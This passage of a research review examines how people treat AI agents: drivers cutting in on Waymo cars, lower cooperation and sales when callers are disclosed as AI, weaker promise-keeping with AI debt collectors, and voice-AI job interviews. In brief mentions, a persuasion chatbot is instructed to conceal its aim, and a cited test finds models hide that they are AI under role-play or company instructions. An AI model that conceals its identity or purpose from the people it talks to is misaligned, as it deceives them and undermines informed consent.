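The mix of vehicles and places could also make the comparison misleading. The Waymo group contains one company's cars, while the comparison group contains whatever other traffic was within 75 metres. *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026), a simulator study, shows how the mix of vehicles can distort results. After the researchers added automated trucks to the traffic, the share of time drivers spent following at under one second's distance fell from 13.9% to 7.7%. This was because they were following trucks more often, and people leave more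 room behind a truck. Behind a given type of vehicle, they drove as closely as before, so the drop didn't show that automation had made them more careful. Rahmani and colleagues cite similar doubts from Jiao and colleagues (2024) about earlier findings that people follow self-driving cars more closely. Those findings may come partly from the way such cars collect the data.

The detection of cut-ins also seems to have been rough. The median lane change lasted 0.6 seconds, barely above the method's minimum of 0.5. In the Waymo cases, the median of the smallest distance during the lane change was 12.10 metres, which is larger than the median gap on entry. That would be impossible if the smallest distance were taken from a set that included the gap on entry, so the two may have been measured between different points. Given all these problems, the difference in how closely people cut in is real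 but modest, and there is little basis for saying how much of it, if any, is exploitation.

### Waymo becomes more assertive

The cars in these recordings probably also drove more gently than the ones on the road now. Waymo's motion dataset goes back to 2021. Bindley (2025) reported in the *Wall Street Journal* article *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* that by late 2025 the company had been changing how its cars drive. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, said that the company wanted its cars to be "confidently assertive" and that this was necessary for expanding in San Francisco, because cars that are too passive disrupt traffic. For example, they would now cross a double yellow line to get round a stopped delivery truck. At a busy four-way stop, Bindley saw one set off alongside the car next to it instead of waiting its turn.

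Ludwick explained the change as a response to cars getting stuck and holding up others. Bindley compares the cars to a nice guy who is tired of being taken advantage of. But a car may need to be more assertive in a crowded city even if every other driver is considerate, so the change is not evidence that drivers had been exploiting Waymos. It does match the drawback that Millard-Ball predicted for cars that always give way.

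Making a car sometimes hold its ground lowers *p*, whatever the motive. With the laboratory payoffs, the car would have to hold its ground in more than 60% of encounters before yielding became the other driver's better choice. If a driver loses 1,000 points in a crash, about 3% is enough. Exploitation therefore looks harder to discourage in laboratory Chicken than it would be on a road where people fear a collision.

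Waymo cannot let its cars hit people who refuse to yield, but it can have the cars move first. When a Waymo sets off early at a four-way stop, the other driver sees it moving and faces only the choices in the right-hand column of the Chicken table, where yielding earns 20 and pushing ahead means a crash. In the laboratory version, both players chose at the same time and neither could commit to a choice beforehand. Moving first works only while the other driver believes that the car will keep going. A driver convinced that it will always brake at the last moment can still push ahead, just as players with automatic steering drove straight at each other.

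Alhuraish and colleagues make two suggestions that work against each other. They recommend that self-driving cars keep an extra buffer of at least two metres from vehicles that might cut in, which would make each cut-in safer but could also encourage drivers to cut in more often. They also ask whether the cars should be a little less predictable, so that drivers find them harder to exploit, provided that they still avoid collisions. That would make *p* uncertain again, but it would disadvantage people who rely on the car being predictable.

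Pedestrians are among those people. One man told Bindley he was caught off guard when a Waymo began to accelerate as soon as he had walked past the front of it on a crossing. Waymo said at the time that its cars had 91% fewer crashes involving serious injury than human drivers, but that figure covered 100 million miles, much of it presumably driven in the older style. A new measurement of cut-ins would cover drivers who are still learning how the new style works, some of whom will remember the old one.

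## Telling people that the caller is an AI

Other drivers can recognise a Waymo by the sensors on its roof, but someone who hears a fluent voice on the phone has no such clue. The company behind the call therefore largely decides whether she learns that the caller is an AI. Results from economic games suggest that disclosure reduces cooperation somewhat. In the best-known field experiment, it reduced a finance company's sales by about four-fifths. Both effects are negative, but they may have little else in common.

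### A bot that did better in disguise

*Cooperating with machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2018) compared 25 algorithms to find one that could build a cooperative relationship with a stranger over many rounds of a game. Only one, S++, did well on every measure. S++ computes a set of strategies from the game's payoffs and has an aspiration level, the amount it treats as achievable in each round. It picks a strategy that could reach that level, plays it for several rounds, and then adjusts the level based on what it earned.

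S++ did less well with people, reaching mutual cooperation in fewer than 30% of rounds, though people did not cooperate consistently with one another either. Crandall and colleagues then let players send messages from a fixed list before each round, and extended the algorithm to announce its plans and take account of its partner's. In the final study, 66 volunteers played three games, including Chicken and a prisoner's dilemma, on a screen that hid who or what their partner was. Messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both between a person and the algorithm and between two people. Many players could not tell the algorithm from a person.

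Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) tested what happens when people know their partner is a bot in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*. The 698 participants each played at least 50 rounds of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which the bot was S++. About half of the participants had false information about their partner.

People cooperated in 46% of rounds when they played the bot and 41% when they played a person, averaged over what they believed their partner to be. Believing that the partner was a bot lowered cooperation by about ten percentage points. If the two effects add up, a disguised bot would get cooperation in about 51% of rounds, a person known to be a person in 46%, and an openly labelled bot in 41%. This is the trade-off between openness and efficiency, since labelling the bot lowers cooperation by about twice as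 much as replacing a person with a bot raises it.

These are averages, and the gap changed during the game. Cooperation between people declined, while the bot kept its partners' cooperation steady, so by the end people cooperated with the labelled bot about as much as with each other. The label made no significant difference in the first round, but it did in the second and third, whatever the partner had done up to then. The bot's learning may have increased the label's effect later in the game. S++ lowers its aspiration level when its partner defects, which makes it less likely to try for mutual cooperation, and the level fell further when players knew they were facing a bot.

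As a simple remedy, Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues told another 190 people that their partner was a bot, but added that people seem to do better if they treat it like a human. The advice made essentially no difference, although it was probably sound, since players who cooperated more with the bot tended to earn more.

The bot in this experiment was S++, which sends no messages. The messages that doubled cooperation in the earlier study came from a partner whose identity was hidden, so neither experiment shows how well messages would work if people knew a machine had sent them. This is a large gap for anyone interested in sales agents, because their work consists almost entirely of sending messages.

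### ChatGPT decides, a person gets the money

In *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2024) had an early version of ChatGPT make decisions for some of their 2,905 participants, who still received whatever those decisions earned. Someone who was mean to the AI was therefore knowingly taking money from a person.

The participants played five games. In the coordination game, two players each picked one of five planets and earned more if they picked the same one. The ultimatum game used 10 points, and the second mover in the trust game could return up to 6.

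| Decision | Human partner decides | ChatGPT decides |
|---|---|---|
| Trust game: share who sent money | 73% | 62% |
| Trust game: points returned | 2.55 | 2.35 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: share who cooperated | 57% | 49% |
| Stag Hunt: share who cooperated | 77% | 70% |
| Coordination game: share who picked the most popular planet | 69% | 60% |
| Ultimatum game: points offered | 4.81 | 4.53 |
| Ultimatum game: lowest offer accepted | 4.12 | 4.17 |

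Dvorak and colleagues calculated that these choices would lower average earnings by 6%, with the smallest loss in the prisoner's dilemma (3%) and the largest in the ultimatum game (10%). Trust fell from 73% to 62%, whereas the American first movers in Karpus and colleagues' study trusted an AI as readily as a person. Dvorak's participants rated the AI as slightly less trustworthy and cooperative than people, and said they cared less about equality when it was making the decision. Both mistrust and a weaker sense of obligation seem to have affected their choices, even though a person stood to benefit.

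Another group of players knew that their partner might have handed the decision to ChatGPT, but not whether this had happened. They behaved as if they were dealing with a person, in all five games. On an index that combined all the decisions, they scored 0.71, compared with 0.69 for decisions towards a known human and 0.65 towards a known AI. They were not naive about it. Most expected other people to delegate, and partners who could do so secretly delegated 42% of their decisions. (When delegation was visible, the figure was 38%.)

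Players cooperated less when they were certain an AI was deciding, but not when there was only a good chance of it. The design may partly explain this. Players in the open conditions made two decisions side by side, one for a human partner and one for the AI, which encourages people to treat the two differently. Players who did not know whether their partner was an AI made only one decision. A buyer dealing with a single agent also makes only one, so the differences in the table could be larger than those among real buyers.

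### The loan calls

The field evidence comes from a finance company that was offering its customers loan renewals. Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Machines vs. Humans*, randomly assigned more than 6,200 of these customers to receive a tightly scripted sales call from a chatbot or a human worker. Some of the human callers were proficient and others inexperienced. According to INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times* (2019), a press release from the journal's publisher, some customers called by the chatbot were told what it was at the start, others after the conversation or after the purchase, and others never.

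When customers weren't told that the caller was a chatbot, it sold as much as the proficient workers and four times as much as the inexperienced ones. Telling them before the conversation cut purchases by more than 79.7%, so the chatbot then sold somewhat less than the inexperienced workers.

Customers thought that the disclosed chatbot knew less and had less empathy. They were curt with it, and the calls were much shorter. The chatbot's performance does not seem to have been the problem. *Data analysis of AI chatbot disclosure Dataset* (Sisodiya, 2025), a student's account of the experiment and its data, describes an analysis of the recordings in which the undisclosed chatbot matched proficient workers on both knowledge and empathy. Sisodiya's plot of how long customers stayed on the line shows that many hung up within seconds when the disclosure came early. But Luo and colleagues report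 that the drop in purchases remains after accounting for hang-ups, so customers who stayed seem to have bought less too.

Disclosure did less damage when it came later and when customers had used AI before. The timing result is less useful than it sounds, because telling customers after they have decided cannot change their decision. That condition is effectively the same as not disclosing at all. Only disclosure between the conversation and the decision tests whether customers who liked the caller still do after learning it is an AI.

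### A refused loan is not a defection

In relative terms, the 80% drop in sales was much larger than any drop in the games. A drop of ten percentage points from a cooperation rate of about 50% is a fall of a fifth. Trust in Dvorak's experiment fell by 15%, and cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell by 14%. In absolute terms, the comparison depends on how many people buy in the first place. If 20 in 100 customers would have renewed, an 80% drop is 16 percentage points, but if only 5 would have, it is 4.

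The motives are also different. A player who defects against a cooperative bot earns more by doing so, but a customer who ends a sales call takes nothing from the company, so algorithm exploitation cannot explain the lost sales. Mistrust might, and the nearest decision in the games is the first move in the trust game. But a first mover worries about whether her partner will be fair, while the loan customers doubted whether the caller knew the product and cared about them. They may also have concluded that a company that has a machine call thousands of people probably hasn't chosen any of them with much care.

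Customers could also hang up in the first few seconds, before the chatbot had shown that it was any good. A player in the game who dislikes bots is stuck with one for 50 rounds, which gives a good bot time to win her over. Much of the label's harm on the phone came around the start of the call, but in the game the label had no detectable effect on the opening move.

The results also differ in who loses from disclosure. When cooperation falls in a prisoner's dilemma, both players usually earn less, so it is fair to say that disclosure sacrifices "efficiency". The loan experiment measured what disclosure cost the seller, but a customer who turns down a renewal may be no worse off, and some are probably better off. Luo argues in the press release that chatbots benefit customers because savings on labour let companies charge less. Even if that is true, lower prices don't tell us whether these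 customers needed the loan.

It is therefore only weak evidence that the machine penalty from the games holds in the field. The direction is the same, but most of the drop probably comes from people's judgements about competence and their freedom to walk away, neither of which the games measured.

### Has the effect shrunk?

The loan calls took place before the current generation of language models, when most people had never had a long conversation with a machine. Telling people that the caller is an AI may do less harm now.

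A second field experiment with phone calls found a far smaller effect. In *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, Xu, Dai and Yan (2026) studied 11,000 truck drivers who received calls from the automated dispatcher of YunYou Freight, a Chinese truck-sharing platform. Disclosure reduced the drivers' response rate by about 11%. Making the voice sound more human, with features such as interjections and filler words, increased responses, conversation length and drivers' intention to accept orders by 5.6% to 26.9%.

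A simple explanation for the difference between 80% and 11% is that the drivers wanted what the caller had to offer. They had joined the platform to find freight, and the call was about freight. Responding to a dispatcher is also a smaller step than renewing a loan. Better technology is not a good explanation. The paper's journal reference dates from 2022, so the dispatcher was probably not a current language model either.

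The most recent commercial evidence comes from online shops. Tannenbaum (2026), in *Selling in the Wild*, tested a sales agent called Javo on 100 websites between May and September 2026. On 20 of them, the study randomly offered visitors a chat with either Javo, which said in its greeting that it was an AI, or the site's own staff. Of the visitors who wrote to Javo, 11.26% bought, booked or became a sales lead, compared with 11.20% of those who wrote to staff. Satisfaction was 4.42 out of 5 for Javo and 4.43 for staff. A conversation cost $0.06 with Javo and $3.40 with staff.

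If disclosure had cut Javo's success by 80%, an undisclosed Javo would have converted about 56% of the people who wrote to it, five times the human staff's rate. That is hard to believe, so we can rule out an effect that large among people who choose to chat, but not among other visitors. Tannenbaum did not randomise disclosure, and visitors who dislike AI could have read the greeting and decided not to write.

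The trial also warrants some caution. Tannenbaum founded and runs the company that sells Javo, and reports no study registration or independent statistical review. Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10.0% compared with no agent, and by 16.9% compared with a general-purpose model in the same chat window. Together these results imply that the general-purpose model earned the sites about 6% less per visitor than having no agent, which looks odd because only 8% of visitors wrote to it.

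Neither experiment repeats the loan call with a current model and randomised disclosure. Grabe and Lübke (2025) registered a trial with a closer setting, *Justification for AI Use*, in which they planned to have a language-model agent phone 8,000 customers of a large technology company to arrange appointments. They vary whether the agent explains why an AI is calling, for example because this gets the customer an earlier appointment. The registry entry, last updated in November 2025, contains no results. The trial could show whether a better introduction keeps people on the line, but its main comparison is between two introductions, not between a disclosed and an undisclosed AI.

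The effect of disclosure therefore seems small today when people start the conversation themselves. For unsolicited calls, including debt collection, the 80% loss figure is too old to use as a forecast, but these newer experiments do not provide an estimate to replace it.

### Labels that tell people little

Disclosure can only change behaviour if people learn something from it. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults discuss a policy with a chatbot that tried to persuade them to support it. Support rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent AI label, and the results rule out a label effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction. Afterwards, 98 to 99% of participants in every group said they had been talking to an AI, including those who had seen no label. They had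 presumably recognised it by its polished, fact-filled style.

A third group saw the label along with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its aim. Support in this group rose by only 6.3 points. These participants also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and favoured stronger penalties against it, so the disclosure hurt the principal as well.

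Participants in this online experiment about opinions had to exchange at least two rounds of messages before they could move on, so it cannot show how many people would have ignored the chatbot on seeing the label. Still, it suggests that people are getting used to dealing with an AI in text chats but continue to care about the purpose behind it.

People can also respond well to learning an AI's purpose. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) reports a market game in which consumers with a problem had to choose an expert who could undertreat or overcharge them. When experts were not liable for failing to solve the problem, consumers were less willing to approach a language model than a human expert. In another version, human experts could delegate to a language model and choose its objective. If consumers could see the objective, they favoured experts who had chosen one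 that served both sides, and the market did better than one with only human experts. If the objectives were hidden, the gain disappeared. The buyer of the used car may likewise learn more from reading the owner's instructions to the agent than from being told that it is an AI.

A label may also matter little when nobody can tell what the AI did. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, put three people in a public goods game with a program that the screen described as either a human or an AI. In each of ten rounds, every player had 100 tokens and afterwards saw only the group's total contribution.

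Contributions were on average 0.4 tokens lower with the AI label, and the 90% confidence interval ran from 3.75 tokens lower to 2.95 higher. Mutzner and colleagues conclude that any effect is smaller than 5 tokens, but they set that threshold after registering the study. Their model also treats the 236 players as independent, although players in the same group influenced each other, so the real uncertainty is probably somewhat greater.

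It also made no significant difference whether the program contributed everything, nothing, or the previous round's average. If players did not react much to a fourth member who gave 100 tokens every round or one who never gave any, it is not very surprising that they didn't react to its label. Mutzner and colleagues narrowed their claim in the August 2026 version of the paper, where they call the equivalence "bounded" and limit it to anonymous groups that see only totals. They contrast this result with work by Makovi and colleagues, who found a machine penalty when players believed that all their partners were machines. Players labelled as AI also fare worse in three-player bargaining.

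An agent that moderates a forum or contributes to a shared budget might benefit from this kind of anonymity, but a sales agent cannot, because the customer deals with it alone and hears everything it says.

### What the law now requires

Many companies no longer have the choice that Luo and colleagues studied of whether and when to disclose that a caller is an AI. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to make sure those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious from the context. The information must come no later than the first interaction, which rules out the late disclosure that reduced the drop in loan sales.

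California's bot law, passed in 2018, is narrower. It prohibits using a bot online to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or influence their vote. A company that clearly discloses the bot is not liable. The law covers websites and apps, so it probably doesn't cover phone calls like those in the loan experiment.

Legal duties do not guarantee that a person who asks whether a caller is an AI will be told the truth. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) tested how often AI models disclose that they are AI when a user asks directly. The rate varied widely between models and fell when a model was playing a role. A company's instructions could suppress disclosure entirely.

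In Europe, an undisclosed AI caller is now mainly useful as a research baseline, and researchers will find it hard to use one lawfully outside a laboratory. Companies have to compare a disclosed AI with a human, as Tannenbaum did, or one form of disclosure with another, as Grabe and Lübke planned to. Uncertainty about whether an AI is involved, as in Dvorak's games, is likely to last longer. Article 50 covers systems that interact with people directly, and if someone asks a chatbot how to answer an offer and then types the reply herself, her counterpart is arguably not interacting directly with the chatbot.

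## Debt collection calls and promises made to a machine

Debt collectors can seldom take payment during a call. They usually get a promise to pay by that evening or the next day, and a borrower who breaks it has more to spend in the meantime. A lender that replaces its collectors with AI needs to know whether people keep promises made to a machine. In economic games, people seem to keep them less reliably than promises to a person when doing so means giving up money. A very large study of overdue loans in China found the same pattern, though a weaker sense of obligation is only one of several possible causes.

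### Why people keep costly promises

Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, had pairs of students in Jena exchange short messages before a random draw made one of them the dictator. The dictator could take €14 and leave the other with nothing, or take €10 and give the other a five-in-six chance of €12. Most students had promised to choose the generous option, and keeping that promise cost a dictator €4.

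Dictators might have kept their promises because they cared about keeping their word for its own sake, or because they would have felt guilty about disappointing someone who was counting on the money. To separate these motives, Vanberg swapped the partners in half of the pairs after the messages were sent. Dictators knew about the swap and could read the messages their new partner had received from someone else. The new partners did not know about the swap, so they expected about as much as the old ones.

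Dictators who had made a promise chose the generous option 73% of the time if they still faced the person they had made it to. If they faced a stranger who had received the same promise from somebody else, they did so 54% of the time, about as often as dictators who had promised nothing. A promise therefore seems to create an obligation to the particular person who received it. (Later experiments found that the other person's expectations matter too.)

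The wish not to disappoint someone and the sense of owing them one's word could each be weaker when people make a promise to a machine. A program has no hopes to disappoint, although the company it calls for may, and people may not feel bound by a promise to a program. But someone who keeps promises out of self-respect might keep them no matter who hears them.

### Promises to language models

*LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a preregistered experiment with 1,152 participants. People played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, each with a new partner, and exchanged two rounds of messages before each choice. The partner was either another person or a language-model agent with one of three personas. The "cooperative" agent tried to help its partner, the "selfish" one pursued its own earnings, and the "fair" one balanced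 its own interest against the joint interest, with a slight preference for its own.

When players knew whether their partner was a person or an agent, only the fair agents got about as much cooperation as people did. Players cooperated 0.11 standard deviations less with the fair agents than with people, a difference that was not statistically significant. The gap was 0.52 standard deviations for the cooperative agents, even though those agents always kept their word, so it looks like algorithm exploitation.

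Players cooperated equally often with fair agents and with one another, but this was the result of two differences of similar size that offset each other. Players more often agreed to cooperate with fair agents than with one another, but they also broke those agreements more often, even though they rated the fair agents as more trustworthy than human partners. An agent that is good at getting people to agree can apparently make up for their being less likely to keep an agreement with a machine.

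Wang and colleagues also found that people cooperated most with agents that occasionally broke promises. Building unreliability into an agent on this basis would be rash, because the comparison is largely between a cooperative persona that never broke promises and a fair one that sometimes did, and the two also differed in what they wrote and how they reasoned.

*Playing Against the Machine* gives a more favourable picture. In this laboratory experiment (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 234 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Most played against GPT-5.2 and were told that they were facing an AI. After every round there was an 80% chance of another. Participants cooperated with the AI in 49% of rounds when they could not talk to it, in 84% when they could chat before the first round, and in 85% when they could chat before every round. Those who chatted with another person before every round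 cooperated in 76%.

So there was no sign of a machine penalty when people could talk. The AI's advantage over a human partner, 8.4 points before rounding, is less certain because it narrowly missed statistical significance and shrank to three points in the last three games. The people who chatted with the AI were also in a different laboratory from those who chatted with each other, and had two minutes per chat instead of 40 seconds. Because no human pairs played without chat, the experiment can't show that talking removed a penalty.

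Anwar and Georgalos also report that players kept 94 to 98% of their promises to cooperate, and suggest that people feel bound by a promise to a machine. These figures cover conditional offers, to cooperate as long as the other player does, and combine offers made by people with offers made by the AI. Going by the paper's percentages, people made only about 33 of the roughly 960 offers, so the figures mostly describe how often GPT-5.2 kept its promises.

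People cooperated in most rounds after chatting with the AI, but cooperating was also more profitable. A game lasted five rounds on average, so mutual cooperation at 30 points a round paid 150. A player who defected from the start got 37 points in the first round and 17 in each later round if the AI stopped cooperating, for a total of 105. In Wang's experiment, the partner changed every round, so people could gain by breaking a promise without facing retaliation, and they treated their promises to machines more lightly. A borrower's situation has elements of both, because paying costs her money today but she will still be dealing with the company next month.

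### Two experiments on overdue loans

Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, studied a Chinese consumer finance company that lends mostly to people under 30. The company starts phoning borrowers on the second day after a missed payment. Since 2018 it has used AI programs for some of these calls. The programs state the debt, ask for payment within two hours, sort the borrower's reply into one of seven categories and respond from a script. The researchers followed debts that became overdue between April 2021 and late 2022, each for one year.

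One comparison relies on a company rule. When a borrower who had been late before owed 300 yuan (about $42) or less in principal, AI callers almost always kept the case for good. Above 300 yuan, people took over by the sixth day. Borrowers with small debts differ from those with large debts in other ways, so comparing the two groups as a whole would be misleading. But someone who owes 299 yuan is much like someone who owes 301, and borrowers did not know about the rule. If repayment changes gradually with the size of the debt but jumps at exactly 300 yuan, the change of caller is the likely reason.

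In this method, called regression discontinuity, the researchers fit one line to repayment below the cut-off and another above it, then measure the gap between the two lines at 300 yuan. Choi and colleagues had data on about a million debts of 100 to 500 yuan. Borrowers' age, sex, education and credit scores did not jump at the cut-off, and repayment did not jump at 200 or 400 yuan, where the rule stayed the same.

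The company ran a randomised experiment on larger debts. Each month it selected a random tenth of the borrowers who had fallen behind for the second time. AI callers phoned half of them from day 2 to day 5 before people took over, and people phoned the other half throughout. The sample contained 147,424 debts.

The table shows the percentage of the overdue amount the company had collected by each day. Late fees count towards the total, and later payments count for slightly less because the company could have lent the money out again.

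| Days overdue | Just under 300 yuan: AI for good | Just over 300 yuan: people by day 6 | Randomised: AI first, then people | Randomised: people throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16.8 | 20.6 | 18.0 | 26.8 |
| 5 | 41.8 | 46.8 | 38.9 | 51.0 |
| 10 | 58.1 | 65.8 | 61.2 | 63.5 |
| 30 | 73.3 | 82.4 | 73.4 | 74.1 |
| 360 | 82.8 | 87.5 | 80.2 | 80.9 |

In the randomised sample, the AI was 12 percentage points behind human callers by day 5. After people took over its cases, the gap shrank to 2.3 points by day 10 and 0.8 by day 30, but it was still 0.7 at the end of the year. Where the AI kept the case, the gap was 9 points after a month and almost 5 after a year.

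The gap at the cut-off is harder to interpret than the gap in the randomised sample. On day 2, AI callers also handled about 80% of the debts just above 300 yuan, yet collections there were already 3.8 points higher than just below it. If the callers alone explain this, human callers raised collections on the remaining debts by about 19 points, twice the effect in the randomised sample. The company used borrowers' characteristics to decide which of these cases to give to people, so it may have chosen the cases where they would raise collections most.

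Human callers also phoned borrowers' "emergency contacts", which the AI largely did not do. Borrowers had named these contacts, typically parents and colleagues, when they signed up. On day 15, about a third of the calls about debts just above the cut-off went to emergency contacts, compared with 2% below it. Some of the human advantage on small debts therefore comes from the pressure borrowers feel when family or colleagues know that they owe money. This does not explain the gap on the first day of calls in the randomised sample, when neither human callers nor the AI phoned emergency contacts much.

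### Do promises to an AI bind less?

The company's callers try to get an explicit promise to pay. Choi and colleagues looked at the first call that each borrower in the randomised sample answered on day 2:

| | AI caller | Human caller |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers who promised to pay | 44% | 65% |
| Paid something that day, among those who promised | 34% | 54% |
| Paid something that day, among those who did not | 22% | 28% |
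| Paid something that day, all borrowers | 27% | 45% |

Borrowers were 21 points less likely to make a promise to the AI, and they kept those promises less often. Choi and colleagues suggest that promises to an AI carry less moral weight. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the last three rows show that borrowers who promised nothing also paid less often after a call from the AI. If that 6-point difference applied to everyone, it would account for about a third of the total gap, leaving 11 or 12 points connected in some way with promises.

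The company counted promises differently for AI and human callers. A promise to the AI meant payment the same day, while a promise to a person could mean payment by the end of the next day. That should have made same-day payment more common after a promise to the AI, so the lower rate is more striking. The AI also recorded promises that borrowers had not made. A research assistant read 100 transcripts that the AI had labelled as containing a promise and found none in 16 of them. If such borrowers paid as rarely as others who had promised nothing, the true share of promises to the AI kept that day rises from 34% to about 37%, which is still far below the 54% for promises to people.

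The borrowers who made promises to the AI may have differed from those who made promises to a person, and this is harder to rule out. Those who promised the AI paid less often, whereas they should have paid more often if the AI had won over only borrowers who were going to pay anyway. But some may have said "okay" because it was the quickest way to get rid of a machine, and in several of the sample transcripts the borrower says little else. A borrower who did this never meant to make a promise, so her failure to pay doesn't show that people feel freer to break promises to a machine. To measure the effect of promises themselves, the company would have had to choose at random which borrowers its callers asked for one.

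Call length is easier to account for. The AI's calls lasted 28 seconds on average and the human callers' 47, possibly because the AI was worse at answering questions or holding people's attention. When Choi and colleagues looked only at first calls made between 9 and 9.30 in the morning, the human callers' calls were shorter than the AI's, at 24 seconds against 29. Borrowers were still 22 percentage points less likely to make a promise to the AI.

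The same morning calls raise a doubt about the moral explanation. Within an hour, 11% of those who had promised the AI had paid, compared with 12% of those who had promised a person. By the end of the day, the figures were 40% and 60%. If borrowers felt less bound by a promise to the AI from the start, one might expect some difference in that first hour. The gap emerged later in the day, when human callers were following up. They typically called back about an hour and a half after a promise, while the AI called back after more than three and a half hours.

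Choi and colleagues tried to measure the effect of call frequency by comparing human callers who habitually called more or less often, since the company assigned borrowers to them at random. By their estimate, the longer intervals between the AI's calls explain about 1.7 points of its 8.8-point shortfall on day 2, and its slower follow-up after promises explains perhaps another 1.4. These figures extrapolate from people who call back after 90 or 105 minutes to a machine that takes 214, so they could be far off. Still, the error would have to be large for call frequency to explain the whole gap.

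This also assumes that borrowers knew they were talking to an AI. Choi and colleagues say its voice was easy to recognise as not human, but they did not survey borrowers about it. In the sample transcripts, the AI names the company but never says that it is an AI. Borrowers were about as likely to hang up within ten seconds on the AI as on a human caller, unlike the customers who hung up on the disclosed sales chatbot, so they either did not mind the AI or took a while to notice. Most probably did notice, but the study cannot separate the effect of knowing from the effect of a stilted conversation.

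### The payments that came later

In both promise experiments with language models, players collected their money at the end and had no further dealings with whoever ran the AI. Games like these cannot show whether talking to an AI makes people less cooperative with the company behind it months later. The debt study could, because the company kept recording the same borrowers' payments.

Of the borrowers whom the AI had called first, 62.7% missed their next monthly payment, compared with 60.4% of those whom only people had called. The gap narrowed but was still 1.3 percentage points at the twelfth payment. Choi and colleagues conclude that contact with the AI alienated borrowers from the company in general. If so, the company keeps losing money because of the AI's poor performance long after a person has taken over the case, and a trial that ended on day 30 would not have measured most of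 that loss.

The company's procedures suggest a less emotional explanation. A borrower who fell behind again normally got the same kind of first caller as before. People in the AI group could therefore expect a few days of calls from a machine if they missed another payment, and many found that this was what happened. They may have felt no resentment and just learned that being late was less unpleasant for them than for others. By the twelfth payment, some had been through several rounds of AI calls, so the later figures do not measure the effect of one brief contact.

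That does not explain why the company never quite recovered the original payment. To test whether any weak start does lasting damage, Choi and colleagues looked at borrowers whose first call came on a weekend or from an inexperienced caller. Both groups paid less at first, by 1.5 and 1.1 points, but caught up within days. This suggests that the AI did something that ineffective people do not, but the test is too weak to show it. About 6% of the AI's shortfall on day 5 remained after a year. The same share of the weekend shortfall would be about 0.1 points, far too little to detect. Choi and colleagues also warn that these human callers were much more effective than the AI. Another possible explanation is that some borrowers had the money on day 3 and had spent it by day 6.

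The loss on the original payment is also small. On the average overdue amount in the randomised sample, 0.7 points is about 10 yuan, or $1.50. Even after the researchers subtracted callers' pay, the company did slightly worse by starting with AI when they weighted debts by size, but not when they weighted them equally. Neither calculation includes the cost of developing the software or of recruiting and managing more than 2,000 callers.

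How well a current voice model would do is uncertain. The company upgraded its AI five times during the study, mainly to understand speech better. The largest improvement raised collections by 3 points over the first five days, but human collectors then collected less from day 6, and there was no sign that the lasting damage shrank. All of these versions answered from scripts, whereas a language model can respond to what a borrower says. In *Everyone is unique*, Yang (2026) tested 16 language models on a benchmark of debt negotiations with varied borrower personas, and most struggled. A benchmark cannot show whether real borrowers would pay, or whether they would miss the next payment.

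### Job interviews with a voice AI

People have responded much better to a newer voice AI in job interviews. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, ran a field experiment with a recruitment company that received about 70,000 applications for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. The company randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with a language-model voice agent, or a choice between the two. The agent said at the start that it was an AI, and applicants knew that human recruiters made every hiring decision.

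Of the applicants assigned to the AI, 9.7% received an offer, compared with 8.7% of those assigned to a recruiter. The AI group was also 18% more likely to start a job and 17% more likely to still be in it a month later. The two groups accepted offers at similar rates and were about equally willing to recommend the company. Only 5% of the AI group ended the interview because they did not want to talk to an AI, and another 7% of interviews had technical problems. The company's recruiters had predicted that the AI would do worse.

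These results measure cooperation with an AI only indirectly. The AI's interviews covered more topics and drew out more of what recruiters look for, and the recruiters then gave better scores, so the rise in offers reflects their decisions as well as the applicants' behaviour. Applicants' later behaviour is closer to the later payments in the debt study. Among those who accepted an offer, the AI group was 6% more likely to start work and 6% more likely to stay for a month. Contact with an AI therefore doesn't always damage people's later dealings with the company that uses it.

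The study covers one recruitment company, one labour market and one type of job. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in hiring, also points out these limits. After the experiment ended, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the company.

The gains in offers and retention come from applicants who had no choice of interviewer, so freedom to choose cannot explain them. Among applicants who were offered a choice, 78% picked the AI, but this may not reflect trust. Those who picked it had lower test scores on average, and some may have hoped for an easier interview.

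What applicants stood to gain probably matters more. An applicant who answers the AI's questions fully improves her own chance of a job, and the company also wants good answers. A borrower who does as the AI asks has less money afterward. Like the applicants, the truck drivers who answered an automated dispatcher and the customers who renewed loans with an undisclosed chatbot were being offered something. All three groups could serve their own interests by cooperating with the machine, whether or not they felt any obligation to it.

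The debt study partly tests this, because paying is harder for some borrowers than for others. Among the small debts, the AI's long-run shortfall was only about 2 points for borrowers with good credit scores and largest for those with poor ones, as expected if the AI can remind people but not persuade them. In the randomised sample, however, starting with the AI did the most lasting damage among borrowers with good scores. The difficulty of paying may explain why an AI collects less while it is making the calls, but not why the effect continues after those calls end.

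## Bargaining with an AI that represents a person

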